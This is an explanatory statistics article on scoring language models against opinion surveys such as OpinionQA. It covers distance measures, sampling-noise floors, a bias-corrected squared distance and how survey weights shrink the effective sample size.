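# How sampling noise and survey weights limit the measured match between language models and public opinion

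## What is compared when a model is scored against a survey?

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. Chat assistants, which run on these models, give opinions when asked, and some researchers now use them as cheap stand-ins for survey respondents, so it matters how closely their answers resemble those of a real population. The usual test gives the model a multiple-choice question from an opinion survey and compares the spread of its answers with the spread among survey respondents. Researchers call the closeness of the two spreads distributional alignment. A model that always picked the most popular answer would do badly on this test, because people disagree and the test measures how closely the model matches the share of people who chose each answer.

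Much of the work goes back to OpinionQA, a dataset that Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* and built from 15 polls by the Pew Research Center, an American research organisation. It contains 1,498 questions and the individual answers to them, so anyone can compute the answer shares for US adults as a whole or for any of 60 demographic groups. The polls come from Pew's American Trends Panel, a standing panel whose members fill in online questionnaires in rounds that Pew calls waves. Pew recruited the first panelists through telephone surveys that dialled random numbers, according to the methodology of its report *America's Complex Relationship With Guns*. For a gun policy survey four years later, Pew Research Center (2021) described recruiting panelists by randomly sampling residential addresses, which gives nearly every US adult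 some chance of selection.

Other surveys serve the same purpose. *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses* (2026) uses the Cooperative Election Study, with about 60,000 American adults, and *Mind the Gap* (Shankar, S P and colleagues, 2026) uses Pew surveys from 12 Asian countries and territories. *Can Model Answer Probabilities Represent Survey Populations?* (2026) still uses OpinionQA, drawing on five of its waves, which Pew fielded between 2017 and 2021.

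### From respondents to shares

In *Large language models simulate intersectional synthetic identities*, Rennard and Xypolopoulos (2026) give the US population's weighted answers to a question about how much people worry about not being able to pay their bills: 0.34 for "a lot", 0.40 for "a little" and 0.26 for "not at all". An item with the same wording and options appears in Pew Research Center's *Wave 25 March & Wave 26 April Combined Final Topline* (2017). Pew put it to a half-sample of 1,970 panelists and published similar shares of 35, 41 and 24 percent.

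Each respondent picks one option, which counts as 1 for that option and 0 for the others. The share of option $k$ is then a weighted sum over respondents $h$:

$$\hat p_k = \sum_h w_h\, x_{hk}, \qquad \sum_h w_h = 1,$$

where $x_{hk}$ is 1 if respondent $h$ chose option $k$. With equal weights and five respondents, two of whom worry a lot, two a little and one not at all, the shares are 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. Pew supplies unequal weights, which let people of a kind that the sample has too few of count for more. The list of shares that comes out, $\hat p$ = (0.34, 0.40, 0.26) in the bills example, is the survey estimate.

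### From a model to shares

A model has no respondents to count, and researchers obtain its distribution in three ways.

Santurkar and colleagues compute a model's answer distribution from its token probabilities. They give the model the question with lettered options, take the probabilities of "A", "B" and "C" as the next token, discard everything else, and rescale the rest to sum to one. If a model gives 0.45 to "A", 0.27 to "B", 0.18 to "C" and 0.10 to all other continuations, dividing the first three by 0.90 yields the model distribution $q$ = (0.50, 0.30, 0.20). The calculations below use this invented model, which overstates how many people worry a lot.

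The second way is repeated sampling, in which the researcher has the model answer as one person many times and counts the answers. Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *Emulate or Estimate?*, collected 100 free-text answers per question and had another model sort them into the survey's options. Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024), in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, instead asked for a string of 30 letters in a single reply. With so few draws, even sampling from the exact human shares would give somewhat different shares by chance.

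The third way is to ask the model to state the distribution as percentages. Rennard and Xypolopoulos use a variant in which the model divides 1,000 hypothetical respondents among the answer options.

The three do not agree. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, ran OpenAI's GPT-4o on 100 OpinionQA questions. When they pooled the answers of 100 simulated people, an average of 46 percent of the answers would have had to change to reproduce the survey. When they asked once for the whole distribution, the figure was 22 percent. The pooled answers were concentrated on too few options because GPT-4o varied its answers too little. It gave the same answer all 50 times on 57 percent of the combinations of persona and question that they repeated. Grief-Albert and colleagues found the pattern partly reversed for base models,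 which have only learned to continue text and have had no further training to follow instructions. In simulated interviews, base models came closer to the survey than their instruction-trained versions did.

Rennard and Xypolopoulos note that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 rejects requests for token probabilities and that Anthropic's interface does not expose them, so researchers must sample answers from these models or ask them to state a distribution. Any published score therefore depends on both the model and the method used to measure its answers, and comparing two models means little if the methods differ.

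### Four ways to measure the gap

The share of answers that would have to change is the total variation distance (TV), half the sum of the absolute differences:

$$TV(\hat p, q) = \tfrac12 \sum_k |\hat p_k - q_k| = \tfrac12(0.16 + 0.10 + 0.06) = 0.16.$$

The sum is halved because it counts each answer that moves from one option to another twice. TV runs from 0, for identical distributions, to 1, for distributions with no option in common. For example, Rennard and Xypolopoulos report that people earning $100,000 or more answer the bills question with shares of 0.12, 0.43 and 0.45, which puts them at a TV of 0.22 from the population as a whole.

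TV takes no account of the order of the options. Compare a model at (0.50, 0.24, 0.26), which has moved 16 percent of people from "a little" to "a lot", with a model at (0.50, 0.40, 0.10), which has moved the same number all the way from "not at all". Both have a TV of 0.16, though the second error is plainly worse. Santurkar and colleagues chose the Wasserstein distance for this reason. It is the least average number of steps along the answer scale by which answers must move to turn one distribution into the other. For ordered options one step apart it equals the sum of the gaps between the cumulative shares, where $K$ is the number of options:

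$$W(\hat p, q) = \sum_{k=1}^{K-1} \Big| \sum_{i \le k} (\hat p_i - q_i) \Big|.$$

In the running example, the model's share for "a lot" is 0.50 and the survey's is 0.34. For "a lot" and "a little" combined, the shares are 0.80 and 0.74. The gaps are 0.16 and 0.06, which sum to $W$ = 0.22. For the two models just compared, $W$ is 0.16 and 0.32. $W$ assumes that neighbouring options are equally far apart, so that going from "a lot" to "a little" is as large a change as going from "a little" to "not at all". For options without an order, such as a list of policy priorities, the numbering would be arbitrary, so TV is the safer choice.

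Two further measures come from information theory. The Kullback–Leibler divergence weights the logarithm of the ratio between the two shares by the first of them:

$$KL(\hat p \,\|\, q) = \sum_k \hat p_k \ln \frac{\hat p_k}{q_k} = 0.34 \ln\frac{0.34}{0.50} + 0.40 \ln\frac{0.40}{0.30} + 0.26 \ln\frac{0.26}{0.20} \approx 0.052.$$

Swapping the two distributions changes the result to 0.054, so the measure is not an ordinary distance, which would be the same in both directions. A bigger problem when comparing models with surveys is that the measure becomes infinite if the model gives zero probability to any option that a respondent chose. This happens with models that repeat one answer over and over.

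The Jensen–Shannon divergence avoids the infinity. It takes the midpoint $m$ of the two distributions, here (0.42, 0.35, 0.23), and averages the divergence of each from it:

$$JS(\hat p, q) = \tfrac12 KL(\hat p \,\|\, m) + \tfrac12 KL(q \,\|\, m) \approx 0.013.$$

With base-2 logarithms, the value is 0.019 out of a maximum of 1. Shankar and colleagues use both this measure and OpinionQA's. Some researchers report the square root of this measure, which would be 0.14 here, so it helps to check which one a figure represents.

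### From a distance to a score

OpinionQA turns the Wasserstein distance into a similarity. On a scale with $K$ options the largest possible distance is $K-1$, when everyone in one distribution sits at one end and everyone in the other at the opposite end. Santurkar and colleagues divide by this maximum, subtract from one, and average over the $J$ questions:

$$A = \frac1J \sum_{j=1}^{J} \left( 1 - \frac{W(\hat p^{(j)}, q^{(j)})}{K_j - 1} \right).$$

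The bills question contributes 1 − 0.22/2 = 0.89. If a second question had four options and a distance of 0.60, it would contribute 1 − 0.60/3 = 0.80, and the average of the two would be 0.845. Santurkar and colleagues leave refusals out of the calculation, compare them separately, and place a final hedging option such as "Neither" at the mean position of the other options. Rennard and Xypolopoulos keep refusal as an ordinary option, which affects the score because GPT-4o-mini put 5.1 percent of its simulated respondents there, against 0.7 percent in the survey.

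The invented model's score of 0.89 is less impressive than it sounds. On the bills question, a guess that gives each of the three options one third has a Wasserstein distance of only 0.08 from the survey's shares and scores 0.96. The worst possible answer, with everybody at "not at all", still scores 0.46. Nearly half of the scale is therefore out of reach on this question, and the scores that a half-sensible model might get are all near the top. Any ranking then depends heavily on differences in the second decimal, which are the differences that noise in the survey can most easily produce.

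Many later papers skip the conversion and report the mean TV, where lower is better. Meister and colleagues call this measure "distributional alignment", so better aligned models have lower alignment figures in their tables. Grief-Albert and colleagues report both TV and Wasserstein distance. The stated distributions of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had a mean TV of 0.142 on 59 economic questions, averaged over the general public and six demographic groups, compared with 0.271 for the uniform guess.

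### The survey and the population

All these formulas compare $q$ with $\hat p$. The conclusions that people draw from them usually concern something else, namely what Americans think. Three objects are in play, and the rest of the subject depends on keeping them apart:

- the population distribution $p$, the shares that would come out if every US adult answered this question, in this wording, at that time;
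- the survey estimate $\hat p$, the shares in the sample that Pew happened to draw;
- the model distribution $q$, obtained in one of the three ways above.

Nobody has observed $p$. (Notation varies, and it can mislead: Rennard and Xypolopoulos write the survey's shares as $p$ and put the hat on the model's.)

Pollsters express the gap between $\hat p$ and $p$ as a margin of error. For a single percentage from a simple random sample of $n$ people, the margin at the customary 95 percent level is

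$$1.96 \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

At a true share of 50 percent and 1,000 respondents, this is 1.96 × 0.0158, or about 3 points, and Rasmussen Reports' *Questions* (2017) states the same margin for a poll of 1,000 American adults. It means that if the pollster drew many such samples, about 95 in 100 would give a figure within 3 points of the true one. Because of the square root, halving the margin takes four times as many people. The formula also understates the margin for a weighted panel. For the 3,930 panelists who took part in both spring 2017 waves of Pew Research Center's panel, it gives 1.6 points, while Pew, which takes the weighting into account, states 2.8.

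A margin of error applies to one percentage, while a distance adds up the discrepancies on all the options of a question and ignores their signs. If chance makes a survey's figure for "a lot" one point too high on one question and one point too low on the next, the two errors cancel in an average of the percentages but not in an average of the distances, because each error pushes its distance up from zero.

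Suppose that the true shares on the bills question were 0.36, 0.39 and 0.25. A model that gave exactly these shares would be right about the population. Against the survey's 0.34, 0.40 and 0.26 it would nevertheless show a TV of 0.02 and an OpinionQA score of 0.985. A second model that reproduced the survey's figures to the last digit would score a perfect 1 and be wrong about the population by the same 0.02. Rennard and Xypolopoulos put the difficulty in a few words: "The ground truth is itself an estimate". How far it can mislead on one question has a simple bound, because TV obeys the triangle inequality:

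$$|TV(q, p) - TV(q, \hat p)| \le TV(\hat p, p).$$

The claim is about the model's distance from the population, which differs from the measured distance by at most the survey's own error. An error of 0.02 would not change the conclusion about the hypothetical model at 0.16, but it could reverse the ranking of two models at 0.03 and 0.04.

The error in any one survey is unknown, but its typical size follows from the number of respondents and how the pollster chose and weighted them. The noise floor is the average distance between a perfect model, one equal to $p$, and the survey result, taken over all the samples the pollster might have drawn. For scores where higher is better, the equivalent limit is the noise ceiling, which is the perfect model's average score and lies below 1.

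## How far from the survey would a perfect model land?

A perfect model's distance from the survey is the survey's own error, so the noise floor depends only on how far a sample's answer shares usually fall from the population's. The formulas in this section assume a simple random sample, in which every adult has the same chance of selection and every answer counts equally. Weighted panels such as Pew's have a higher floor for the same number of respondents.

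### Total variation

If a share $p_k$ of the population would choose option $k$, each respondent counts as 1 with probability $p_k$ and as 0 otherwise, so each response has variance $p_k(1-p_k)$. The survey's share is the average of $n$ independent responses, so its variance is $p_k(1-p_k)/n$. If 34 percent of the population worry a lot about their bills and a pollster asks 1,000 people, the standard deviation of the survey's share is $\sqrt{0.34 \times 0.66 / 1000}$, or 0.0150.

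The standard deviation is built from squared errors, while TV adds up absolute ones. Converting one into the other requires the shape of the error's distribution, which for samples of any reasonable size is close to a normal curve centred on zero. For a normal error $Z$ with standard deviation $\sigma$, the mean absolute value is

$$E|Z| = 2\int_0^\infty \frac{z}{\sigma\sqrt{2\pi}}\, e^{-z^2/2\sigma^2}\, dz = \sigma\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}} \approx 0.798\,\sigma.$$

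The survey's estimate of the 34 percent share is therefore off by 0.0120 on average. The same calculation gives 0.0124 for "a little" (40 percent) and 0.0111 for "not at all" (26 percent). The average TV is half the sum of these three errors, or 0.018.

The three errors are not independent, since every extra person who lands in one option is missing from another. This does no harm, because the mean of a sum equals the sum of the means whether or not the parts are related. Rennard and Xypolopoulos derive their noise floor by these steps and arrive at the general formula:

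$$E[TV(\hat p, p)] \approx \frac12 \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi n}} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \sqrt{p_k(1-p_k)}.$$

For a question with four equally popular options, each square root is $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75} = 0.433$ and the sum is 1.73. The floor comes to $0.691/\sqrt n$:

- 0.155 with 20 respondents
- 0.069 with 100
- 0.022 with 1,000

Reducing the distance between a perfect model and the survey to 0.01 would take nearly 4,800 respondents. With 20 respondents, a perfect model would appear to assign 15 percent of people to the wrong answer option.

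The formula uses the population's shares, which nobody knows. Researchers use the survey's shares instead, which makes little difference because $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ changes slowly with $p$. If the true share for "a lot" were 0.36 instead of 0.34, the square root would be 0.480 instead of 0.474. For the 1,970 panelists who answered Pew's version of the bills question, the formula gives a floor of 0.013, before adjusting for weights. The invented model in the previous section, at 0.16, is far above this floor.

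On a question with two options, TV is the error in one percentage, and the floor is about two fifths of the margin of error (0.798 divided by 1.96). With 1,000 respondents and a 50–50 split, the floor is 1.3 points. That is an average, and in one sample out of 20 a perfect model would show an error larger than the 3.1-point margin.

With four equally popular options and the same 1,000 respondents, the TV distance has a mean of 0.022 and a standard deviation of about 0.009, so a distance of 0.03 would not be unusual for a perfect model. A few odd respondents cannot cause much of this scatter, because a calculation in *ℓp Testing and Learning of Discrete Distributions* (2014) implies that changing one person's answer moves the distance by at most $1/n$.

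Benchmarks usually report an average over many questions. Because means add, the floor for that average is the average of the individual questions' floors, even when the same people answered every question.

### The other measures

The Wasserstein distance on an ordered scale adds up the gaps between cumulative shares. A cumulative share is an ordinary proportion too, the proportion of people who chose option $k$ or anything before it. If $F_k$ is its value in the population, its variance in the survey is $F_k(1-F_k)/n$, and the argument goes through as before:

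$$E[W(\hat p, p)] \approx \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi n}} \sum_{k=1}^{K-1} \sqrt{F_k(1-F_k)}.$$

$W$ counts each movement only once, so there is no factor of one half. For four equally popular options, the cumulative shares are 0.25, 0.50 and 0.75, and the square roots sum to 1.37. The floor is then 0.109 steps along the scale at $n$ = 100, which gives OpinionQA's score a noise ceiling of 1 − 0.109/3, or 0.964.

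For the squared distance, $\sum_k (\hat p_k - p_k)^2$, no normal curve is needed. The mean of each squared error is the variance by definition, so the floor is exactly

$$E\Big[\sum_k (\hat p_k - p_k)^2\Big] = \frac1n \sum_k p_k(1-p_k).$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence takes one more step. Write the survey's share as $p_k + \delta_k$, where $\delta_k$ is the sampling error. When the errors are small, expanding the logarithm leaves

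$$KL(\hat p \,\|\, p) \approx \frac12 \sum_k \frac{\delta_k^2}{p_k},$$

since the terms in $\delta_k$ alone sum to zero. *Concentration Bounds for Discrete Distribution Estimation in KL Divergence* (2023) uses the same quadratic approximation. Replacing each $\delta_k^2$ with its mean, $p_k(1-p_k)/n$, cancels the $p_k$ in the denominator. What remains is half the sum of $(1-p_k)/n$, and as the shares add up to one this equals

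$$E[KL(\hat p \,\|\, p)] \approx \frac{K-1}{2n}.$$

The result is in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. It depends on the number of options and the number of respondents, but not on how popular each option is. Van der Hoeven, Olkhovskaia and van Erven (2025), in *Nearly Minimax Discrete Distribution Estimation in Kullback-Leibler Divergence with High Probability*, give the full distribution behind this mean. As $n$ grows, the distribution of $n$ times the divergence approaches that of half a chi-squared variable with $K-1$ degrees of freedom. The chi-squared variable itself has mean $K-1$. $K$ counts only options that somebody in the population would choose.

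They state this for the divergence in the other direction, $KL(p \,\|\, \hat p)$, which has the same approximation but is infinite if an option that some people hold has no respondents in the sample. This happens often, since an option that 1 percent of people favour goes unchosen in 37 percent of samples of 100. The common remedy is to add a fictitious respondent to every option, which alters the survey's shares. Van der Hoeven and colleagues report that this brings the mean divergence down to at most $(K-1)/n$, twice the figure above.

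The same $(K-1)/2n$ is also the average amount by which a sample's entropy falls below the population's. Entropy, $-\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$, measures how evenly opinion is spread over the options, so a small group of respondents tends to look more united than the people it represents. Rennard and Xypolopoulos add $(K-1)/2n$ to the entropy of each human group, a step known as the Miller–Madow correction, before checking whether a model's simulated answers are more or less spread out than real ones.

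The Jensen–Shannon divergence compares each distribution with their midpoint, which is only $\delta_k/2$ from either. Halving the error divides its square by four, so the floor is about $(K-1)/8n$ nats. The square root, which some researchers report using base-2 logarithms, has a floor of about 0.068 at $n$ = 100 and 0.021 at $n$ = 1,000 for a four-option question, almost the same as for TV.

### What the answers themselves do to the floor

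The table compares two questions with four options each. On the first, the options are equally popular. On the second, people largely agree, with shares of 0.90, 0.06, 0.03 and 0.01. The row for OpinionQA's score gives the ceiling, and the other rows give the floor.

| Measure | Formula | Even split, n = 100 | Even split, n = 1,000 | Lopsided, n = 100 | Lopsided, n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
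| Total variation | $\frac12\sqrt{2/(\pi n)}\,\sum\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ | 0.069 | 0.022 | 0.032 | 0.010 |
| Wasserstein distance | $\sqrt{2/(\pi n)}\,\sum\sqrt{F(1-F)}$ | 0.109 | 0.034 | 0.048 | 0.015 |
| OpinionQA score | $1 - E[W]/(K-1)$ | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.984 | 0.995 |
| Squared distance | $\sum p(1-p)/n$ | 0.0075 | 0.00075 | 0.0019 | 0.00019 |
| Kullback–Leibler (nats) | $(K-1)/2n$ | 0.015 | 0.0015 | 0.015 | 0.0015 |
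| Jensen–Shannon (nats) | $(K-1)/8n$ | 0.0038 | 0.00038 | 0.0038 | 0.00038 |

Increasing the number of respondents tenfold divides the floor for TV and Wasserstein distance by about 3.2 and the floor for the other three distances by ten. The other three fall faster only because they behave like squared distances. A model's real error is also squared in them, so the faster drop does not make them less noisy in any useful sense.

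The lopsided question has less than half the TV floor of the even one, because sample results vary less when nine people in ten give the same answer. For TV and Wasserstein distance, a model will therefore tend to score better on questions that people agree about, and for groups whose members agree with each other, even if it predicts the population's answers equally well throughout. Scores also improve with group size. On the evenly split question, a perfect model would average 0.964 for a group of 100 people and 0.989 for one of 1,000, and a reader might well conclude that the model represents the larger group better.

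An even split is the worst case for TV. Han, Jiao and Weissman (2014), in *Minimax Estimation of Discrete Distributions under ℓ1 Loss*, give the largest mean error that any question with $K$ options can have in a large sample. Converted to TV, it is

$$\frac12\sqrt{\frac{2(K-1)}{\pi n}},$$

which is also what the floor formula yields when all shares equal $1/K$. This makes a handy upper limit when only the number of options and respondents is known. With 100 respondents it is 0.080 for five options and 0.120 for ten. Han and colleagues also show that for large samples no other way of estimating the shares from the same answers has a smaller worst case. A researcher cannot count on a cleverer reading of the answers to bring the floor down.

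### Accuracy in small samples

The formulas for TV and Wasserstein distance use a normal approximation, which may be inaccurate when only two or three respondents choose an option. Because the floor matters most for small groups, Rennard and Xypolopoulos tested the TV formula by simulation. They drew samples from known distributions, where the correct floor can be computed, and found that the formula was within 0 to 4 percent of it for samples as small as 20 respondents. When the formula was wrong, it overestimated the floor.

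An exact calculation is possible as well. The eighteenth-century mathematician Abraham de Moivre found a closed expression for the mean absolute error of a proportion, whose history and later relatives are the subject of *Closed Form Summation for Classical Distributions* (1991). If $X$ of $n$ people choose an option with true share $p$, then

$$E\left|\frac{X}{n} - p\right| = 2p(1-p)\,\max_j\, b(n-1, p; j),$$

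where $b(n-1, p; j)$ is the probability that exactly $j$ of $n-1$ people choose it. For four equally popular options and 20 respondents this gives a floor of 0.152, compared with 0.155 from the normal approximation. For the lopsided question with 100 respondents, where the rarest option can expect a single supporter, the two figures are 0.0315 and 0.0322.

*Mean Absolute Deviations of Sample Means and Minimally Concentrated Binomials* (Mattner, 2003) tabulates constants for checking the approximation on a 50–50 question with an even number of respondents. The exact value replacing 0.798 is 0.778 for ten people and 0.796 for 100, so the formula slightly overstates the floor. With an odd number of respondents, the formula can slightly understate the floor, as with 21 people, where it gives 0.087 and the exact floor is 0.088. These differences are too small to affect a judgement about a model.

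The approximations for the two divergences are less accurate when an option is very rare. For the lopsided question with 100 respondents, the approximate mean of the Kullback–Leibler divergence is 0.015, while the true mean is about 0.016.

### Why the floor cannot simply be subtracted

A model's excess error is its measured distance from the survey minus the floor, which is the distance a perfect model would show. If the floor is 0.07 and a real model's distance is 0.20, its excess error is 0.13. Researchers do report this difference, but it underestimates how far the model is from the population.

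Subtracting a perfect model's average measured error from another model's can understate how far off the other model is. Suppose the population is split 50–50 on a two-option question, a pollster asks 1,000 people, and a model puts the first option at 55 percent. If the survey finds 51 percent, the model appears to be 4 points off, and if it finds 49 percent, the model appears to be 6 points off. These differences cancel, so the model's measured error averages 5.0 points. A perfect model would predict 50 percent, so sampling error in either direction adds to its measured error, which averages 1.3 points. Subtracting 1.3 from 5.0 gives 3.7 points for a model that is really 5 points off.

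For a model that is really $b$ away from the population, with a normal sampling error $Z$ of standard deviation $\sigma$, the mean measured error on a two-option question is

$$E|b + Z| = \sigma\sqrt{\frac2\pi}\; e^{-b^2/2\sigma^2} + b\left[1 - 2\Phi\!\left(-\frac b\sigma\right)\right],$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $x$. At $b = 0$ the whole expression is the noise floor. As $b$ grows, the first term fades and the second approaches $b$. For the 50–50 question with 1,000 respondents, in percentage points:

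| True error of the model | Mean measured error | After subtracting the floor |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.26 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.51 | 0.24 |
| 2 | 2.16 | 0.89 |
| 3 | 3.04 | 1.77 |
| 5 | 5.00 | 3.74 |

The sampling error here has a standard deviation of 1.6 points. Once a model's true error is about twice that or more, the measured error is close to the true error and needs almost no correction. Subtraction still removes 1.26 points, and gives the right answer only for a model with no error.

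Rennard and Xypolopoulos acknowledge that subtracting the floor over-corrects where a model's true error is much larger than the noise, and they treat their excess errors as understated. A mean excess error is a lower limit on the distance from the population, provided that the floor is right, because the mean of $|b + Z|$ can never be more than $|b|$ plus the mean of $|Z|$. The same inequality holds for TV and Wasserstein distance with any number of options.

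Comparisons between groups of different sizes are less reliable. Suppose a model is truly 5 points off for both a group of 100 people and a group of 1,000, each split 50–50. The mean measured errors are 5.8 and 5.0 points, so the model looks somewhat less accurate for the smaller group than it is. Subtracting the two floors, 4.0 and 1.3, distorts the comparison more than the noise did, because it leaves 1.8 and 3.7 points and makes the error for the smaller group appear to be half that for the larger one.

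Noise also narrows the measured gap between good and bad models, because it lowers the good models' scores more. In the previous section, a uniform guess scored 0.96 on the bills question. If the published shares were exactly right and a new survey had 100 respondents, a perfect model would average 0.964 and the uniform guess 0.943, so a true difference of 0.04 would shrink to about 0.02.

### A correction that works

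Squared distance does not have this problem. For a fixed model distribution $q$, each option's squared difference splits into the model's error, the survey's error and a cross term:

$$(\hat p_k - q_k)^2 = (p_k - q_k)^2 + (\hat p_k - p_k)^2 + 2(p_k - q_k)(\hat p_k - p_k).$$

The survey's error $\hat p_k - p_k$ is zero on average, so the cross term vanishes in the mean. What is left is the true squared distance plus the variance, and the noise adds the same amount however good or bad the model is. Subtracting an estimate of the variance gives

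$$\widehat{D^2} = \sum_k (\hat p_k - q_k)^2 - \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_k \hat p_k(1-\hat p_k),$$

whose mean is exactly the squared distance between the model and the population. The divisor is $n-1$ because a sample slightly understates its own variance. Using $n$ instead makes a difference of 5 percent to the correction at 20 respondents and hardly any at 1,000.

The model that is 5 points off has a true squared distance of 2 × 0.05², or 0.005. With 100 respondents, noise adds 0.005 on average, so the mean measured value is 0.010. With 1,000 respondents, noise adds 0.0005, so the mean is 0.0055. The corrected value averages 0.005 in both cases, which corresponds to 5 points.

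Rennard and Xypolopoulos used this approach to test whether groups defined by more characteristics differ more from the general public. Such groups are also smaller, so sampling noise alone would make them look more distinctive. Both distributions in this comparison come from respondents, so both variances have to be subtracted.

However, squared distance measures something slightly different from TV. If a model wrongly moves 10 percent of people from one option to another, the squared distance is 0.02. If it moves 5 percent from each of two options to each of two others, the squared distance is 0.01, although TV is 0.10 in both cases. Squared distance also ignores the order of the options, but the same correction works for squared gaps between cumulative shares, which do reflect the order, with $\hat F_k(1-\hat F_k)$ in place of $\hat p_k(1-\hat p_k)$.

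The corrected value for a single question can be negative. For a perfect model on the 50–50 question, this happens in about two samples out of three. An average over questions has to include these negative values, because setting them to zero would bring the bias back. Taking the square root for each question separately would also spoil the correction, so the root should be taken after averaging.

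### When the model's answers are a sample too

So far the model's distribution has been a set of exact numbers. When it comes from counting $N$ sampled answers instead, the counts have sampling noise of their own. If the draws are independent, a model whose underlying probabilities equal the population's shares will differ from the survey on option $k$ with variance

$$p_k(1-p_k)\left(\frac1n + \frac1N\right).$$

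All the floor formulas then hold with $1/n$ replaced by $1/n + 1/N$, except the one for Kullback–Leibler divergence, which becomes infinite if the model's samples happen to miss an answer that some respondents chose. The correction for squared distance needs a second term of the same form, computed from the model's counts and divided by $N-1$.

The smaller of the two sample sizes mostly determines the TV floor. For four equally popular options and a survey of 1,000 people, the floor is 0.022 if the model's probabilities are known exactly. It rises to 0.031 with 1,000 draws from the model and to 0.072 with 100, the number of answers per question that Grief-Albert and colleagues collected. With 30 draws, the length of the letter strings that Meister and colleagues requested, it is 0.128, but the letters in one reply may not be independent, and the formula is only a rough guide if they aren't.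 In one of their additional tests, Rennard and Xypolopoulos had about ten simulated people answer each question for each group. The floor would then be 0.22, and they warn against using those distributions to judge accuracy.

There is seldom a good reason to let $N$ set the limit, because drawing more answers from a model takes only computing, not the money and time a pollster needs for more interviews. Asking the model to state percentages avoids counting draws, but the percentages can still vary by chance from one request to the next. GPT-4o-mini's stated distributions differed between repeated runs by a TV of about 0.12.

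Drawing more answers from a model cannot correct underlying probabilities that are wrong. In *Understanding Reliability in LLM-based Human Behavior Simulation*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) varied the number of simulated people and also drew equally large samples of real respondents' answers. As the samples grew, the TV between the real answers and the full human distribution fell steadily towards zero, while the models' TV levelled off well above zero. On a question about which German party people feel closest to, the largest Qwen3 model they tested had a TV of 0.318 with ten simulated people, 0.163 with 50 and 0.151 with 250.

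The Kullback–Leibler divergence was more erratic in the same experiment. As the sample grew from 200 to 250 simulated people, it rose from 0.71 to 1.24 for this model, while TV barely changed. This is probably because several of the nine parties on the list have few supporters, and the divergence is very sensitive to whether a simulated sample contains any of them.

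## What do survey weights do to the limit?

The floor formulas assume a simple random sample, but the pollsters whose surveys are used to score language models weight their respondents. Weighting changes the answer shares a model has to match and usually makes them noisier.

### How pollsters weight a sample

A group can be underrepresented in a sample because the pollster was less likely to select its members or because they did not take part. Pew Research Center's *The American Trends Panel survey methodology* (2026) shows both in a survey from August 2026. Pew invited every non-Hispanic Asian member of its panel, to have enough of them for separate estimates, but only some of the other members. Non-response had a much larger effect. The recruitment surveys had a response rate of 12 percent, and 74 percent of the respondents Pew then invited to the panel agreed to join. Of those who joined,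 40 percent were still active, and 92 percent of the panelists sampled for this survey completed it. Multiplied together, these rates give an overall response rate of 3 percent.

Weighting each person by the inverse of their selection probability corrects for unequal selection. A panelist whom Pew was certain to select counts as one person, and a panelist with a 50% chance of selection counts as two.

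Nobody knows each person's probability of responding, so pollsters compare the respondents with census figures instead. In post-stratification, they divide people into cells, such as education levels, and weight each cell to its share of the population. If cell $c$ makes up a share $P_c$ of the population and $n_c$ of the $n$ respondents, everyone in it gets the weight

$$w_c = \frac{P_c\, n}{n_c}.$$

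Suppose 60 percent of a population has attended college, but 800 of a poll's 1,000 respondents have. Those 800 people get a weight of 0.75 and the other 200 get a weight of 2. If 30 percent of the first group and 50 percent of the second worry a lot about paying their bills, the unweighted share is 34 percent and the weighted share is 38 percent. The weighted figure is right on average if the people who responded in each group resemble those who did not. This assumption can fail in ways that weighting does not correct.

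Post-stratification on many characteristics at once soon leaves cells with hardly anyone in them. Raking needs only the population totals for each characteristic. It adjusts the weights to match one characteristic at a time, and repeats until they all match. For example, a sample of 100 might have 10 young men, 20 young women, 30 older men and 40 older women, while the population is half male and 40 percent young. Adjusting for sex multiplies the men's weights by 50/40 and the women's by 50/60, which leaves young people at 29 percent. Adjusting for age then raises young people to 40 percent but lowers men to 48.9 percent. After a few more rounds both totals match, and young men make up 17.6 percent of the weighted sample. Their true share of the population could be 15 or 20 percent, because the two totals do not determine it.

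Pew combines these methods. It starts from each panelist's probability of recruitment and adjusts the weights to population benchmarks. It then corrects for who was invited to the particular survey and adjusts the weights again among those who completed it. The benchmarks include education by age and party by race, as well as religion, internet use and the 2024 presidential vote. Finally, Pew trims the weights at the 1st and 99th percentiles.

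### Kish's formula

If every answer has the same variance $p_k(1-p_k)$, the answers are independent and the weights are fixed numbers, then the variance of a weighted share is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat p_k) = \mathrm{Var}\left(\frac{\sum_h w_h x_{hk}}{\sum_h w_h}\right) = p_k(1-p_k)\,\frac{\sum_h w_h^2}{\left(\sum_h w_h\right)^2}.$$

An unweighted sample has variance $p_k(1-p_k)/n$. The weighted sample is therefore as noisy as an unweighted one with

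$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_h w_h\right)^2}{\sum_h w_h^2}$$

respondents, its effective sample size. Dividing $n$ by $n_{\text{eff}}$ gives the design effect, the factor by which the weights multiply the variance. The mean of the squared weights equals the squared mean weight plus the variance of the weights, so

$$\text{deff} = \frac{n\sum_h w_h^2}{\left(\sum_h w_h\right)^2} = 1 + CV(w)^2,$$

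where $CV(w)$ is the standard deviation of the weights divided by their mean. The approximation goes back to the statistician Leslie Kish. Sarig, Galili and Eilat (2023), in *balance*, which describes Meta's software package for weighting surveys, set out its proof and assumptions.

In the college example, the weights add up to 800 × 0.75 + 200 × 2 = 1,000, and their squares add up to 800 × 0.75² + 200 × 2² = 1,250. The effective sample size is 1,000²/1,250 = 800, so the design effect is 1,000/800 = 1.25.

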